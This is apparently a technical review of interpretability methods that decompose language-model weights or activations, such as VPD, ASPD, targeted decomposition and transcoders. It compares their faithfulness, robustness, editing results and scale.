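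VPD also needs a more powerful predictor of causal importance. In the toy tests, each subcomponent had its own small network, which received only that subcomponent's activation. VPD instead uses one eight-layer transformer that takes the inputs to all the decomposed matrices at every position, including later ones. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. The rule that determines when a subcomponent matters may therefore be complex, even though the subcomponent itself is simple.

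### How much of the model it reproduces

Bushnaq and colleagues gave the model's 24 matrices a total of 38,912 subcomponents. After training, 9,972 were alive, meaning their average causal importance was above one in a million. The second layer had 848 live subcomponents, while the first and last had about 3,500 each.

On average, 205 subcomponents had a causal importance above 0 at each token position, about 2 per cent of those alive. That is fewer than nine per matrix, compared with a possible rank of 768.

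The next table shows how well the subcomponents predict text under different masks. The loss is the average cross-entropy on new text. All the decomposed versions leave out the remainder.

| Version of the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with a score above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
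| Only those with a score above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Each subcomponent multiplied by its score | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only those with a score above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column compares each version with the original model at an earlier stage of its training. A figure of 12 per cent means the original had the same loss after about 12,000 of its 100,000 training steps. Loss falls quickly at first and slowly later, so this measure magnifies small differences near the end. An increase of 0.01 in the loss reduces the figure to 82 per cent.

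When the loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by about a fifth. The important subcomponents therefore preserve much of the model's predictive ability, but the shortfall is substantial.

Together, the unimportant subcomponents improve the model's predictions, even though the model can do without any one of them on a given text. The loss is 2.72 with all of the subcomponents and 2.94 with only the important ones. It falls between the two with random masks, which keep the important subcomponents at full strength and leave the unimportant ones at about half strength.

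Bushnaq and colleagues could have trained the decomposition directly to perform well using only the important subcomponents, which would have made the results for that case look almost perfect. They chose not to, because a decomposition could do well on such a test without matching the model's computation, as the lookup table does. They say their recovery figures are better than the 10 per cent that Gao and colleagues reported after replacing one layer's activations in GPT-4, but caution that such comparisons assume both models were trained with similar compute efficiency.

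### An attention behaviour shared between heads

Attention heads often attend to the previous token, which lets the model combine neighbouring words. Researchers usually look for a single "previous-token head" that does this. In the second layer of this model, one head places about 60 per cent of its attention on the previous token, but several others also attend to it substantially.

A head calculates its attention score from a query at the current token and a key at an earlier one. VPD splits the query and key matrices into subcomponents, so each score becomes a sum over pairs. The contribution of one pair is

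(query subcomponent's reading at the current token) × (match between the two write directions) × (key subcomponent's reading at the earlier token)

Each subcomponent covers all six heads in the layer but has separate write weights for each. One pair can therefore affect several heads.

The match also depends on the distance between the tokens, because the model rotates queries and keys according to their positions. If two write directions are the same and the rotation is 30 degrees per token, their match is 0.87 for the previous token, 0 for the token three places back and −0.5 for the token four places back. Real heads combine many such rotations at different speeds.

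In the second layer, 15 query and 48 key subcomponents are alive, giving 720 possible pairs. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one pair, query 316 and key 329, matches strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at longer ones. This pattern appears in several heads. The query subcomponent is causally important at 96.7 per cent of positions and the key subcomponent at 99.8 per cent, as we might expect for a behaviour needed almost everywhere.

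They then ablated the query subcomponents one at a time. Removing query 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, and removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect. This alone doesn't show that the pair is responsible, because query 316 also works with other keys. For example, it works with key 119, which responds to punctuation, newlines and some common words, to direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text.

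In a more specific test, removing only the pair's contribution to the attention scores also eliminated attention to recent tokens across the heads on the example prompts. Together with the ablations, this is good evidence that a single pair produces the previous-token behaviour in several heads.

Sharing the behaviour across heads may let the layer move more information. Each head can carry only 128 numbers, so heads that read different parts of the residual stream could together copy more of the previous token's contents than one head could. The heads' reading directions overlapped about as much as random directions would, or slightly less, which is weak evidence for this explanation.

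A reader of Bushnaq and colleagues' announcement worried that VPD relies on components that matter for only a few tokens, while the circuits most worth finding, such as any that support deception, might be active much more often. A co-author replied that VPD found the previous-token pair even though it is active on nearly every token, but conceded that the method would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer if the model used them all at every position. Doing so should lower the training loss unless the model always used the circuits together, but it is unclear whether training would separate them in practice.

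### How the model predicts "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and optimised new importance scores for this one prediction. They looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that would preserve the prediction, first under random and adversarial masks, then under an easier test in which they multiplied each subcomponent by its score.

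They connected the remaining subcomponents in an attribution graph, as others had done with transcoder latents. An arrow's strength is the gradient of the later subcomponent's reading with respect to the earlier one's, multiplied by the earlier one's reading and its causal importance. They blocked gradients through all other subcomponents, so each arrow measures only a direct effect.

The easier test left six subcomponents in two pathways. In the first pathway, two subcomponents in the first layer's MLP respond to "princess". One of them is active on female names and text about women, but also in some unrelated contexts. Two more, in the last attention layer, carry this signal from "princess" to "lost". In the second pathway, two subcomponents in the third layer's MLP respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely.

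The six subcomponents are a plausible explanation, and they also predict "her" after "The lady lost". But the harder test kept 150 subcomponents, and the two sets behave very differently under adversarial masks.

| Masks | Probability of "her" with 6 important subcomponents | Probability of "her" with 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores used as masks | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

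The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her", but with only those six, the model gives "her" a much higher probability than the full model does. They leave out the parts of the model that support other words and whatever suppresses those parts. The set of 150 represents the model more faithfully, though adversarial masks still lower the probability of "her" below the original 0.586. The researchers did not try to explain all 150.

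The same analysis of "The prince lost" gave 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 from the first prompt at the same positions. With only the six subcomponents from the easier test on the prince prompt, the model predicted "his" even after "The princess lost". Ablating the last subcomponent of the "princess" pathway in the full model also changed the top prediction to "his". Both results suggest that the model predicts "his" unless something indicates a woman.

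A second example shows that the easier test can mislead. After "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with probability 0.547. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the relevant output subcomponents in the second layer's attention, the probability fell to 0.015 in the full model and 0.021 in the circuit with adversarial masks. But when they used the importance scores as masks, the same ablation left the probability at almost exactly 1, which would suggest that the attention layer is irrelevant to the prediction. They suspect that the same problem affects much of the earlier work that searches for the smallest set of parts able to reproduce a behaviour.

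### Editing one subcomponent by hand

If a subcomponent has one clear job, researchers should be able to change that job without retraining the model. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". They couldn't change how the model treats every colon, because colons have many other uses.

They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that respond mainly to the first character of an emoticon, and edited one. They kept its read direction, so it would respond to the same inputs, and replaced its write direction to raise the score for "o". The subcomponent's reading is negative on emoticons, so the new write direction had to point away from the direction for "o".

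For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the weights, on the same matrix. The training objective was to predict "o" after the first character of an emoticon while leaving predictions on the 20 tokens on either side unchanged. One set of adapters was trained on 10 examples and another on 947.

| Side effects measured on | Manual edit against LoRA with 10 examples | Manual edit against LoRA with 947 examples |
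|---|---|---|
| The 20 tokens before and after an emoticon | LoRA better | LoRA better |
| Other tokens throughout the dataset | Manual edit better | LoRA better |

The manual edit did well for a first attempt, since it needed no training and beat the smaller adapters on text unlike their training examples. But the task was favourable. The researchers say they picked it because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. They also think a better write direction could reduce the side effects, because their edit passes through another layer before it reaches the output.

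The experiment measured success only where the edited subcomponent was active. Goodfire, where the project's core researchers work, says in its *Paper Summary* that the edited model predicts all emoticons as shocked faces. The measurements don't establish this, because some emoticons may depend on the other five subcomponents. Goodfire does acknowledge a performance gap between the edit and fine-tuning.

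The adapters also relied on the decomposition, because the researchers chose the training examples by the subcomponent's causal importance. This suggests that when labelled examples are hard to collect, a VPD subcomponent could be used to find them, and ordinary fine-tuning could then make the edit.

### How much robustness is enough

The finished decomposition withstands a short adversarial search but not a long one. On 128 texts of 512 tokens each, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320.

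A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. The longer searches therefore made the model far worse than uniform guessing, even though they could only weaken subcomponents that the decomposition treats as less than fully important. Shi and colleagues conclude that the decomposition only partly satisfies the requirement that unimportant subcomponents can be ablated in any combination.

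Bushnaq and colleagues agree that the decomposition should be more robust, and think better searches during training would help. But they argue that complete robustness is the wrong goal. If a model computes with features in superposition, its inactive circuits always add a little noise, and a sufficiently precise search can combine that noise into a large error. A decomposition that stayed accurate under every such search might have to count nearly all the inactive circuits as important, so its explanations would no longer be short.

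The researchers instead propose a practical standard, that a decomposition is robust enough if it withstands the ablations people are likely to make. This is reasonable for editing a model, where people can check the particular change they have in mind. It is harder to apply to the broader aim of combining many local explanations, because nobody knows in advance which combinations that will involve. The researchers say they don't know how much robustness this aim requires.

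Noise may not fully explain the failures at 160 steps and beyond. The search had to use the same masks for all 128 texts, which was meant to keep it from adapting to the noise in any one of them. But it had tens of thousands of values to adjust, so it could still have adapted to the batch as a whole. Applying the same masks to new texts would help distinguish a general flaw from overfitting.

### From subcomponents to an algorithm

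Even a perfectly robust set of subcomponents wouldn't by itself explain the computation. An attribution graph shows how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular text, but we can't calculate the model's output from the graph. That would require a computational graph, which gives the function connecting each part to the next.

In the earlier example, one neuron computes ReLU(French + question − 1) and the other computes ReLU(French + question). On a French question, where both features have the value 1, each neuron has a gradient of 1 for each feature. The arrows are therefore identical, although the first neuron is active only when both features are present and the second is active when either is. Gradients can also understate an effect. If a head already places nearly all its attention on one token, a small change to that token's score makes almost no difference, but removing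 the score's main source might change the output completely.

To describe the actual functions, researchers would have to work out how subcomponents combine inside MLP neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues roughly measured how often two subcomponents contribute strongly to the same neurons at the same time. In the first layer, many of the strongest interactions were within groups of related subcomponents or involved a few subcomponents that interacted with almost everything. This is encouraging because small groups would be easier to analyse, but the measure does not account for how much an interaction affects the output.

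A short list of rank-one subcomponents does not guarantee a simple computation either, because one rank-one matrix can contain several mechanisms, as the theoretical network with eight circuits in such a matrix shows. The frequency loss addresses that case, but there may be others, and the researchers know of no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

Repeated training runs don't show which decomposition is right either. When the researchers matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run, the average cosine similarity was about 0.52 for read directions and 0.48 for write directions. Both figures were about 0.13 before training, so the runs clearly find some common structure, but many of their subcomponents differ. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, the subcomponents from one run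 are not the model's unique set of mechanisms.

Whether the method will work on larger models is also uncertain. Bushnaq and colleagues' announcement described parameter decomposition as more or less ready to apply at scale to models people care about. But Shi and colleagues note that it has been demonstrated only on models of up to about a hundred million parameters. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied VPD to single matrices from two larger models and reported that the subcomponents were barely interpretable.

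## Comparing and combining the two approaches

Sparse autoencoders return directions, transcoders return replacements for layers, and parameter decomposition returns pieces of the model's own weights. These results can be compatible. If a model represents "French" along some direction, it also has weights that write to this direction and weights that read from it, so a list of directions and a list of weight pieces could both be accurate.

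Some common metrics suit only one of the methods. Explained variance, for example, can't be used to evaluate VPD, because VPD doesn't aim to reconstruct activations. But researchers can compare both methods on how well the model predicts text when it uses only a few parts, whether the texts that activate a part have something in common, and how precisely they can change the model by editing a part.

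The main published comparison, by Bushnaq and colleagues, tests VPD against transcoders rather than residual-stream autoencoders. We can't infer how VPD compares with autoencoders from studies comparing autoencoders and transcoders, because their results conflict. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least as good as autoencoders, but Shi and colleagues report that the Gemma Scope team found them strictly worse for MLP outputs at six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

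*Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) compares transcoders with autoencoders trained on MLP outputs, using a transformer whose MLP layers keep only their most active neurons, so the true directions are known. Transcoders did better on every measure, at every sparsity level and with every design tested. This is surprising, because the autoencoder receives the outputs it has to reconstruct and could have learned the true dictionary. But these MLP layers have the same form as a transcoder, which gives transcoders an advantage they wouldn't have in an ordinary model.

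### VPD against transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers of their small model at once and measured how much the prediction loss rose. They trained the transcoders in the usual way, to match each layer's output. Since a latent and a subcomponent are different things, they counted active parts in three ways:

- *Per module.* This counts active latents in each transcoder and active subcomponents in each weight matrix.
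- *Per MLP output.* VPD needs two matrices to produce one output, and a cross-layer latent contributes to several outputs, so this count adjusts for both.
- *By active parameters.* A subcomponent of an MLP matrix has 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers. A latent of an ordinary transcoder has only 1,536, because it reads and writes directions of 768 numbers each. A first-layer latent of a cross-layer transcoder reads one direction and writes four, so it also has 3,840.

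For a given number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder on all three counts. However, VPD is trained on the model's predictions, which the test also measured, while these transcoders are trained only to imitate layers. Training autoencoders on predictions had already greatly reduced how much they raised the loss, so some of VPD's advantage may come from its training objective rather than from decomposing weights.

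To check this, Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the model's predictions. They used three settings because a transcoder's input can come from the original model or from one whose earlier layers have been replaced, which introduces errors. The table shows the rise in loss for ordinary transcoders and VPD.

| Method and training setting | Rise in the same setting | Rise in a different setting |
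|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, inputs with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 with original inputs |
| Transcoders, original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 with earlier errors |
| Transcoders, one layer replaced at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four replaced |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD loses its lead when the transcoders receive the original inputs, as they did in training. With 16 active latents per layer, for example, the loss rose by 0.23 for transcoders and 0.42 for VPD.

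A transcoder that faithfully imitated its layer would do about equally well in all three settings, so the large differences suggest that transcoders trained together on predictions learn to correct one another's errors. This is good evidence against their mechanistic faithfulness. It is weaker evidence against the faithfulness of ordinary transcoders, which learn to imitate one layer at a time and so cannot learn such corrections.

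VPD may also be stable simply because it trained under more varied conditions. Its random and adversarial masks remove many different combinations of parts during training, including some similar to each of the three settings, whereas each transcoder trained in only one setting. A fairer test would train the transcoders on a mixture of the three settings.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested interpretability by showing a language model several texts that activate a part and one "intruder" text that doesn't, then asking it to find the intruder. A random guess would be right 20 per cent of the time. VPD did about as well as ordinary transcoders, and better than those trained on predictions, but only after the researchers ignored causal importance scores below 0.1. This cutoff seems reasonable because it barely changes the decomposed model's predictions, and BatchTopK already removes weak activations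 from the transcoders.

The comparison covers only MLP layers, so it leaves out VPD's most distinctive result, the ability to find attention behaviours shared between heads.

### What a flat count shows

Giving a transcoder more latents usually makes it use more. Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether this is true of VPD by running it with about 19,000 to 156,000 available subcomponents. In every run, only 6,500 to 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens, and sparsity and reconstruction stayed about the same. By contrast, transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents used nearly all of them.

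This is good evidence that the number of available subcomponents doesn't determine how finely VPD divides the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in every other model they have decomposed. In an earlier experiment, strengthening the penalty on causal importance produced something like feature splitting, but they later traced this to a mathematical bug that allowed negative importance scores.

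A flat count doesn't show that VPD has found the right pieces, though. In the earlier identity-matrix example, two runs could each find two pieces, but different ones.

Something like this may be happening in the language model. Bushnaq and colleagues also tested how well transcoders agree between runs. The average cosine similarity was 0.81 for ordinary transcoders and 0.61 for cross-layer ones, compared with about 0.5 for VPD's read and write directions and 0.28 for its complete rank-one matrices. The parts themselves are therefore more stable in transcoders, although the number of parts is more stable in VPD. Much of this difference seems to come from training on predictions, because ordinary and cross-layer transcoders trained that way scored only 0.44 and 0.35.

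The disagreement between VPD runs also makes a direct test for splitting harder to interpret. The test counted how many parts of a small decomposition had more than one close match in a larger one. In the small transcoder, 57 per cent of latents did, compared with only 2.7 per cent of subcomponents in the small VPD run. But VPD subcomponents from different runs weren't very similar in general, so many may have had no close match. The low rate is therefore weak evidence that VPD subcomponents didn't split.

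### Using activations to choose the weight components

If a matrix can be split in many ways, the model's activations might help us choose among them. In September 2026, Cao and colleagues proposed a method based on this idea, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), which trains a sparse autoencoder and a weight decomposition together.

Ideally, training would measure how every weight component affects every activation feature, and favour decompositions in which each component affects only a few features. With 36,864 of each, this would mean testing about 1.4 billion pairs at every training step. ASPD avoids this by giving each feature its own weight component.

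One encoder reads a residual stream vector r and activates an average of 32 latents. Each latent c has a direction for reconstructing r, as in any sparse autoencoder. It also has a rank-one weight component that reads the direction v_c and writes the direction u_c. The component is on when the latent is active and off otherwise. For an input x to the weight matrix W, the predicted output is the sum over active latents

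ŷ = sum of (v_c · x) u_c

Training minimises two errors, along with a small extra term that revives dead latents:

loss = ‖Wx − ŷ‖² + ‖r − r̂‖²

Here r̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of r. The first error makes the components reproduce what the matrix does, and the second makes the latents describe the residual stream. Both can be calculated without running the rest of the model, whereas VPD has to trace each mask's effect through all the later layers.

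A transcoder for a single matrix is a special case of this method. In this case, the encoder reads the matrix's own input, so r = x, the second error is dropped, and each component reads the same direction as its latent's encoder. The dot product v_c · x is then the latent's value, and ŷ is the sum of latent values times write directions, which is a transcoder without its offsets. Cao and colleagues therefore describe transcoders as a kind of parameter decomposition, but this doesn't fit the usual transcoder, which imitates a whole MLP layer, including its nonlinearity.

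ASPD's separate encoder is useful when a feature is easier to recognise somewhere other than the matrix's input. The input to an attention output matrix, for example, is a list of the individual heads' outputs. ASPD can use the residual stream after attention to decide which components are on, while the components still read from the heads' outputs.

But unlike VPD, ASPD doesn't require its components to add up to the original matrix, or require the ones that are off to be harmless if switched on. It therefore allows a split that VPD would rule out. When a layer returns three overlapping features unchanged, as in the earlier example, ASPD can give each feature its own component. These components don't add up to the identity matrix, but both errors are zero because only the right component is on for each text.

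### How the methods did on larger models

Cao and colleagues compared ASPD and VPD on one matrix in each of three models: an MLP input matrix in GPT-2 small, an MLP output matrix in Gemma 2 2B and an attention output matrix in Qwen3 8B. They also tested a single-matrix transcoder and a version of VPD with an added loss for reproducing the matrix's output.

For the editing test, they trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output and chose one of its latents as a target. They then deleted between 1 and 50 of the matrix's components, choosing those with the largest estimated effect on the target, and measured what share of the total change in latent values occurred in the target.

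| Method | Intruder score: GPT-2, Gemma, Qwen | Target's share of the change: GPT-2, Gemma, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68, 0.62, 0.57 | 4.0%, 1.3%, 5.3% |
| Transcoder for one matrix | 0.54, 0.29, 0.60 | 4.9%, 1.2%, 5.0% |
| VPD | 0.37, 0.20, 0.22 | 1.7%, 0.4%, 2.0% |
| VPD with the added loss | 0.43, 0.25, 0.24 | 0.7%, 0.6%, 2.1% |

Picking the intruder at random would score 0.20, so VPD's components in the two larger models were almost impossible to interpret. Ignoring importance scores below 0.1 raised VPD's score to 0.53 on GPT-2, close to the transcoder's, but only to 0.22 and 0.26 on the larger models.

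Cao and colleagues emphasise how each edit compares with deleting the same number of random components. On Qwen, ASPD's edits were 6.7 times as concentrated on the target as random deletions, and 11.1 times when there were several targets. VPD's were no better than random. About 95 per cent of the change from ASPD's edits still fell on other latents, almost the same share as for the transcoder, whose edits were only 2.5 times as concentrated as random ones. Much of ASPD's apparent advantage over the transcoder therefore arises because its random deletions spread their effects more widely than the transcoder's.

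Edits may spread partly because the on-off switches exist only in the decomposition. Deleting a component from the real matrix also removes its effect on texts where it was supposed to be off. VPD trains with masks that cover this situation, but that didn't help here.

These results don't settle how well VPD works, because it normally decomposes all of a model's matrices together. Cao and colleagues argue that a single matrix in the middle of a large model may have little effect on the final predictions, which would leave VPD with a weak training signal. But adding a local loss didn't help VPD much, so a weak signal can't be the whole explanation.

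VPD also seems to have trained poorly on Gemma. The sets of tokens that activated two different components overlapped by 44 per cent on average, compared with 3 per cent for ASPD. This suggests that VPD had barely separated the matrix into distinct parts. The researchers used the same loss weights for VPD in all three models. They also tried adjusting the sparsity penalty automatically, but the results remained poor.

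Finally, Cao and colleagues were testing their own method, and they chose tests that suit it. None of the scores measures whether components add up to the weights or withstand adversarial masks. We would learn more from a replication with VPD tuned for these models by people experienced with it. So far, the results show only that VPD doesn't work on larger models without further effort.

The evidence for using activation features is also mixed. ASPD's components scored clearly higher for interpretability only on GPT-2 and Gemma. On Qwen, the transcoder did as well as ASPD without reconstructing the residual stream.

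Cao and colleagues also applied ASPD to all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, using 442,368 components in total. They looked for a well-studied circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work had identified attention heads that detect the repeated name and others that steer the model away from it. ASPD found components for both jobs and connections between them. When the researchers removed one pair of query and key components from the weights, a head paid much less attention to the repeated name. This is evidence that the pair matters, but the researchers already knew which heads to examine. Some components were broader than expected. One responded to any token after a name, although the researchers were looking for something specific to "John".

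### Decomposing only what a task uses

Researchers who want to edit one behaviour may not need to decompose the whole model. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey decompose only the weights that the model uses on a chosen set of texts. Besides the toy network test described in earlier sections, they applied the method to two language models.

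Running parameter decomposition only on the chosen texts doesn't work. Suppose these texts only produce activations along (1, 0), and the correct piece reads (1, 0). A piece that reads (1, 5) behaves identically on them, so we can't tell from these texts which piece is correct. But on another text, with the activation (0, 1), the correct piece writes nothing, while the wrong one writes five times its write direction.

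Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore train on ordinary texts as well, and add a catch-all component to each matrix containing everything the subcomponents leave out. The catch-all stays fully on for ordinary texts, but an adversary can remove any fraction of it on the chosen texts, so the subcomponents have to produce the right output there without it. Using a subcomponent incurs a penalty on both kinds of text, but using the catch-all doesn't, which pushes anything not needed for the chosen texts into the catch-all.

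They used the method on the same four-layer model as Bushnaq and colleagues to find the weights needed for CSS, the code that controls how web pages look. This took about 7 per cent of the computation of the full decomposition. It returned 1,638 subcomponents, compared with 9,972 for the full decomposition, and reproduced the model's predictions at least as well. With only these subcomponents, the model's predictions stayed fairly close to the original's on CSS (a KL divergence of about 0.6) but were far from them on other languages (2 or more). Some subcomponents were surprisingly specific, including one that responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing it made little difference outside CSS.

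The researchers also studied a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside its embeddings, about the size of GPT-2 small. Programmers almost always follow "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". The method found 248 subcomponents for these two completions. Removing the subcomponents specific to one completion stopped the model from producing it, with almost no effect on other text. When the researchers swapped the write directions of two pairs of subcomponents, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np".

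The swap is the strongest of these results, because training never optimised for it. The researchers also tried it on only these two pairs, so they didn't pick the best of many attempts. But short, memorised phrases are an easy target, as they acknowledge, and the method has several weaknesses:

- *Merged mechanisms.* If two operations always occur together in the chosen texts, the method may combine them. In the four-layer model, it found 77 subcomponents for the two import phrases, while the full decomposition uses 1,708 on the same phrases.
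- *Missed duplicates.* If a model has two ways of doing something, one may be enough to reproduce its output, and the other ends up in the catch-all. The method missed many such duplicates in a toy model built to contain them, and there are early signs that it missed some for CSS. Someone trying to erase dangerous knowledge could then leave a working copy behind.
- *Known targets.* Researchers have to choose the texts in advance, so the method can't tell them about a behaviour they hadn't thought to look for.

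### Scale and cost

Activation methods have reached much larger models. The table lists the largest published uses of each method covered so far.

| Method | Model | Part covered | Latents or components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | GPT-4 | One layer | 16 million |
| Sparse autoencoders | Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters | Every layer | Mostly 16,000 or 256,000 per dictionary |
| VPD | Four-layer model, 67 million parameters | All 24 attention and MLP matrices | 38,912 |
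| Targeted decomposition | 12-layer model, about 85 million parameters without embeddings | Two phrases | 248 |
| ASPD | GPT-2 small | All 72 attention and MLP matrices | 442,368 |
| ASPD | Qwen3 8B | One matrix | 36,864 |

To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers can run the model once, store its activations, and train two matrices on them. At every training step, VPD has to run the original model, the network that predicts causal importance, and several masked versions of the model. It also has to calculate gradients through most of these.

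Each masked version takes a lot of compute to run. If we split a 768 by 3,072 matrix into 6,144 rank-one pieces, applying all the pieces takes ten times as many multiplications as applying the original matrix. ASPD uses the same kind of pieces, but its local losses avoid most of the other computation.

According to Shi and colleagues, VPD has been demonstrated on models one to three orders of magnitude smaller than the Gemma 2 models that have public dictionaries. They also point out that nobody has tested whether parameter decomposition separates real connections from interference when the interference is known. Separating the two was one of the original reasons for decomposing weights, and researchers could test it on a small model.

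### Weights first or activations first

The argument for starting with weights is that they determine which distinctions the model uses. Goodfire argues that sparse autoencoders find finer features as they get larger, rather than converging on a true decomposition, and that they don't explain why features are arranged as they are. If we knew the model's operations, we could define its features by what those operations read.

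But because VPD's subcomponents differ between runs, a feature defined by one run might not exist in the next. We would still need activations to find out what the subcomponents mean. Bushnaq and colleagues labelled each subcomponent by giving a language model up to 30 passages in which that subcomponent was important, much as researchers label autoencoder latents.

Weight components have an advantage for editing. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* reports that fine-tuning a single number destroyed the 67-million-parameter model's ability to predict German. An edit to a weight component has no effect when the input lacks the direction that component reads, while a steering vector of fixed strength changes the model's activations on every text. One person made this point in the discussion of the experiment, but hadn't tried steering.

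Starting with activations gives us a way to choose between weight decompositions, and it already works on large models. But mistakes in the dictionary can carry over to the weights. Suppose a latent for "short" has absorbed the feature "starts with S", so the general "starts with S" latent doesn't activate on that word. In ASPD, the general latent's weight component would be inactive too, even if the model used the same weights for "short" as for every other word starting with S. The component for "short" would then have to handle both the word and its first letter. A larger dictionary would also produce more weight components, whether or not the model had more operations.

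The best combination would tie components to activation features while still requiring them to add up to the weights and to be harmless when unneeded. Early results aren't encouraging. The intruder score of Cao and colleagues' transcoder on Qwen fell from 0.60 to 0.22 when they added a loss for random masks, and to 0.36 when they required the components to add up to the matrix. They didn't add these losses to ASPD, which they say would take considerable work. They still think random masks could be valuable, because the masks should prevent splitting and make components easier to edit independently.

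A simpler way to use the original weights would be as the starting point for training a transcoder or a parameter decomposition, as guydar suggests in *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc*. Researchers would make several copies of each neuron, scale them down so that the total stays the same, and add a little noise so that the copies can learn different jobs. This might be faster than starting from random directions and might keep the result closer to the model's own computation, but it is untested.

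Targeted decomposition suggests a more practical way to use both methods. Researchers could use a sparse autoencoder to discover an unexpected behaviour, collect texts on which the relevant latents are active, and decompose only the weights that the model uses on those texts. They could then edit the resulting components to test whether these produce the behaviour. The texts would have to include cases that the latents miss because of absorption, or the decomposition could miss part of the behaviour too.
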